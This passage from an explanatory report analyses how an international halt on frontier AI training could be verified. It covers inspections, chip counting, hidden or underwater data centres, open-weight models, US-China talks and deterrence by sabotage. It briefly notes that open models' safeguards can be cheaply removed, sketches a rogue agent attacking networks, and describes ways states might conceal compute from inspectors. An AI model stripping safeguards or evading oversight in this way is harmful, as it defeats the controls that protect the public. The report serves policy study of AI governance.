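| Power records | Large, constant electricity use | Small sites and those with their own generators | Yes, if utilities cooperate |
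| On-site inspection | How many chips a building has, and whether they are on | Buildings that nobody suspects | Yes |
| On-chip records | What a chip has been running | Old chips, and new ones that someone has tampered with | No |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and banned research | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Within about a year |

On-chip records could eventually replace many of the inspectors. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that mechanisms able to resist a capable government were two to five years away. Until then, a halt would depend on inspectors inside data centres, which governments will find intrusive, especially at military sites. The draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at those sites.

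### A likeness to nuclear arms control, and a difference

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, the vehicles that came out. They didn't have to trust the other government or read its secret plans, because missiles are large objects that come from a few special factories. AI chips are small, but they also come from very few factories. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Inspectors could therefore count new AI chips in much the same way.

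Unlike the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A cap on training therefore becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites. An AI treaty would need a body that could lower the limits quickly, as the MIRI draft provides. Countries that joined would be promising to obey future limits they hadn't seen, which is a much greater commitment than accepting a fixed number of missiles.

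### If a state hides a site

A state hiding a data centre might disguise the cooling, generate its own electricity and choose staff for their loyalty. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be hard to conceal. Even the smallest site in that range could defeat the treaty's purpose, because at the draft's assumed speed it could perform about 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in 100 days, 85 times the banned amount.

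Researchers are also considering whether chips could be hidden on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. According to its introduction, it was still unclear whether anyone could build such sites at the scale frontier training needs.

The best time to locate chips is before anyone hides them. Scher and colleagues recommend that intelligence agencies start counting chips before any treaty takes effect, and they doubt that large secret state facilities existed in 2025. Every year without a count makes it harder to establish how many chips each side had at the start.

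### Models that people have already downloaded

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so the MIRI draft lets people keep running the existing ones and only limits how much further they can train them.

A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes how far Chinese open-weight models have spread. The two committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of the models, and they give Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

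The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They expect the models to be harder to remove. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other firms buy without learning where the model came from. In an emergency, many of those firms wouldn't know they were running it.

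Some of these models already have dangerous capabilities. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In cybersecurity, withholding a closed model may delay the spread of its capabilities by less than half a year. The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

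Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The treaty would not prevent that. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $4,000 buys 2,000 hours. At the draft's assumed speed, that is about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations, which is below even the threshold for reporting.

The chairs are worried about dependence on China. They don't propose a halt, but some of their 12 recommendations would affect a halt. They want companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in each product, which would help officials find lawful copies in an emergency. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to build its own open-weight models. Competitive American models might reduce dependence on China, but they would add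 to the capable systems that nobody can withdraw.

A halt could still prevent new open-weight models from being more capable than existing ones, but Chinese developers would need to take part from the start because they make the best open-weight models.

### Stolen weights and countries outside the agreement

Stolen weights cause much the same problem as published ones, except that fewer people have them. A thief wouldn't need a registered cluster to run them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The draft requires good security at monitored sites, which would make theft harder. A training ban would also limit what could be stolen, because no model would be more capable than the best one built before the halt, though that model will be more capable the longer the halt is delayed.

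The draft deals with countries outside the agreement mainly by denying them chips. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them, while members could keep buying both under supervision. This gives a government a practical reason to join even if it doesn't fear superintelligence. It should also stop a company from moving its chips to a country that stayed out. Britain, which rejected calls for a kill switch in September, might be one such country.

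Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China would not accept it as an independent member. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already allows international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

A large country that made its own chips and refused to join would be a much bigger problem. If sanctions failed, the members would have to either let it keep developing advanced AI or attack it.

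### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies dated 28 July 2026, asks the US government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare ways of coordinating later.

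The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Sam Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). CBS News reported that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Axios reported that month that the US had announced both the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In China's more cautious official account, Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan,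 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

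The public statements therefore commit the two governments to keep talking and to have a channel for incidents. The guardrails and the rule on military decisions come from officials' accounts of private meetings. Neither government has promised to limit training, register chips or admit inspectors.

MIRI imagines countries reaching its treaty in stages. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Then they would set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. The incident channel fits the second stage, but there is no public promise to give notice of training runs. The channel could still be valuable in a crisis. If a rogue agent attacked Chinese networks from American servers, an early call might persuade Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered the attack.

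US limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China slow Chinese developers, but they also make a later agreement harder by encouraging smuggling, which leaves no public sales records. BigGo Finance reports that the US tightened these limits just before the Shenzhen meeting. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably been smuggled into China by 2025. Inspectors would have to find those chips before the United States could trust a Chinese halt.

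### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would not require such a treaty. Under this arrangement, rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and argue that the leading powers are already in this position.

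Threatening sabotage requires no signed agreement, which is a great advantage over a shared off switch. A government can make the threat with the spies and weapons it already has, and a rival has less to gain from racing if it believes the threat.

But the threat of sabotage works only if the attacker can find the project. Hidden sites would defeat sabotage as well as a treaty, and the attacker would have no inspectors to help find them. There is also no agreed line that a country must not cross. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, a training run for a dangerous model may look from the outside like a run for an ordinary one. Destroying a data centre would leave copies of the weights stored elsewhere intact. The country under attack might also retaliate, particularly if its project wasn't dangerous.

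Mistaken strikes are likely when the suspected country can't show that it has no secret project. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's secret project would do it 100 units of harm if it succeeded, and that a strike would prevent this but do it 20 units of harm whether or not the project was real. The government gains by striking whenever it puts the chance of a real project above 20 per cent. If it struck each time it put the chance at 30 per cent, and its estimates were accurate, seven strikes in ten would hit sites with no such project. An inspection that lowered its estimate to 5 per cent would prevent the strike.

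Supporters of deterrence can answer that inspections and threats work well together. MSADS, the plan for shared control of computing power, combines them, and so does the MIRI draft, which keeps sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. A treaty without a threat behind it would do little to stop a government that had decided to cheat. But under the MIRI draft, a suspected country would normally have five days to explain itself, and could open the building to inspectors, before any attack.
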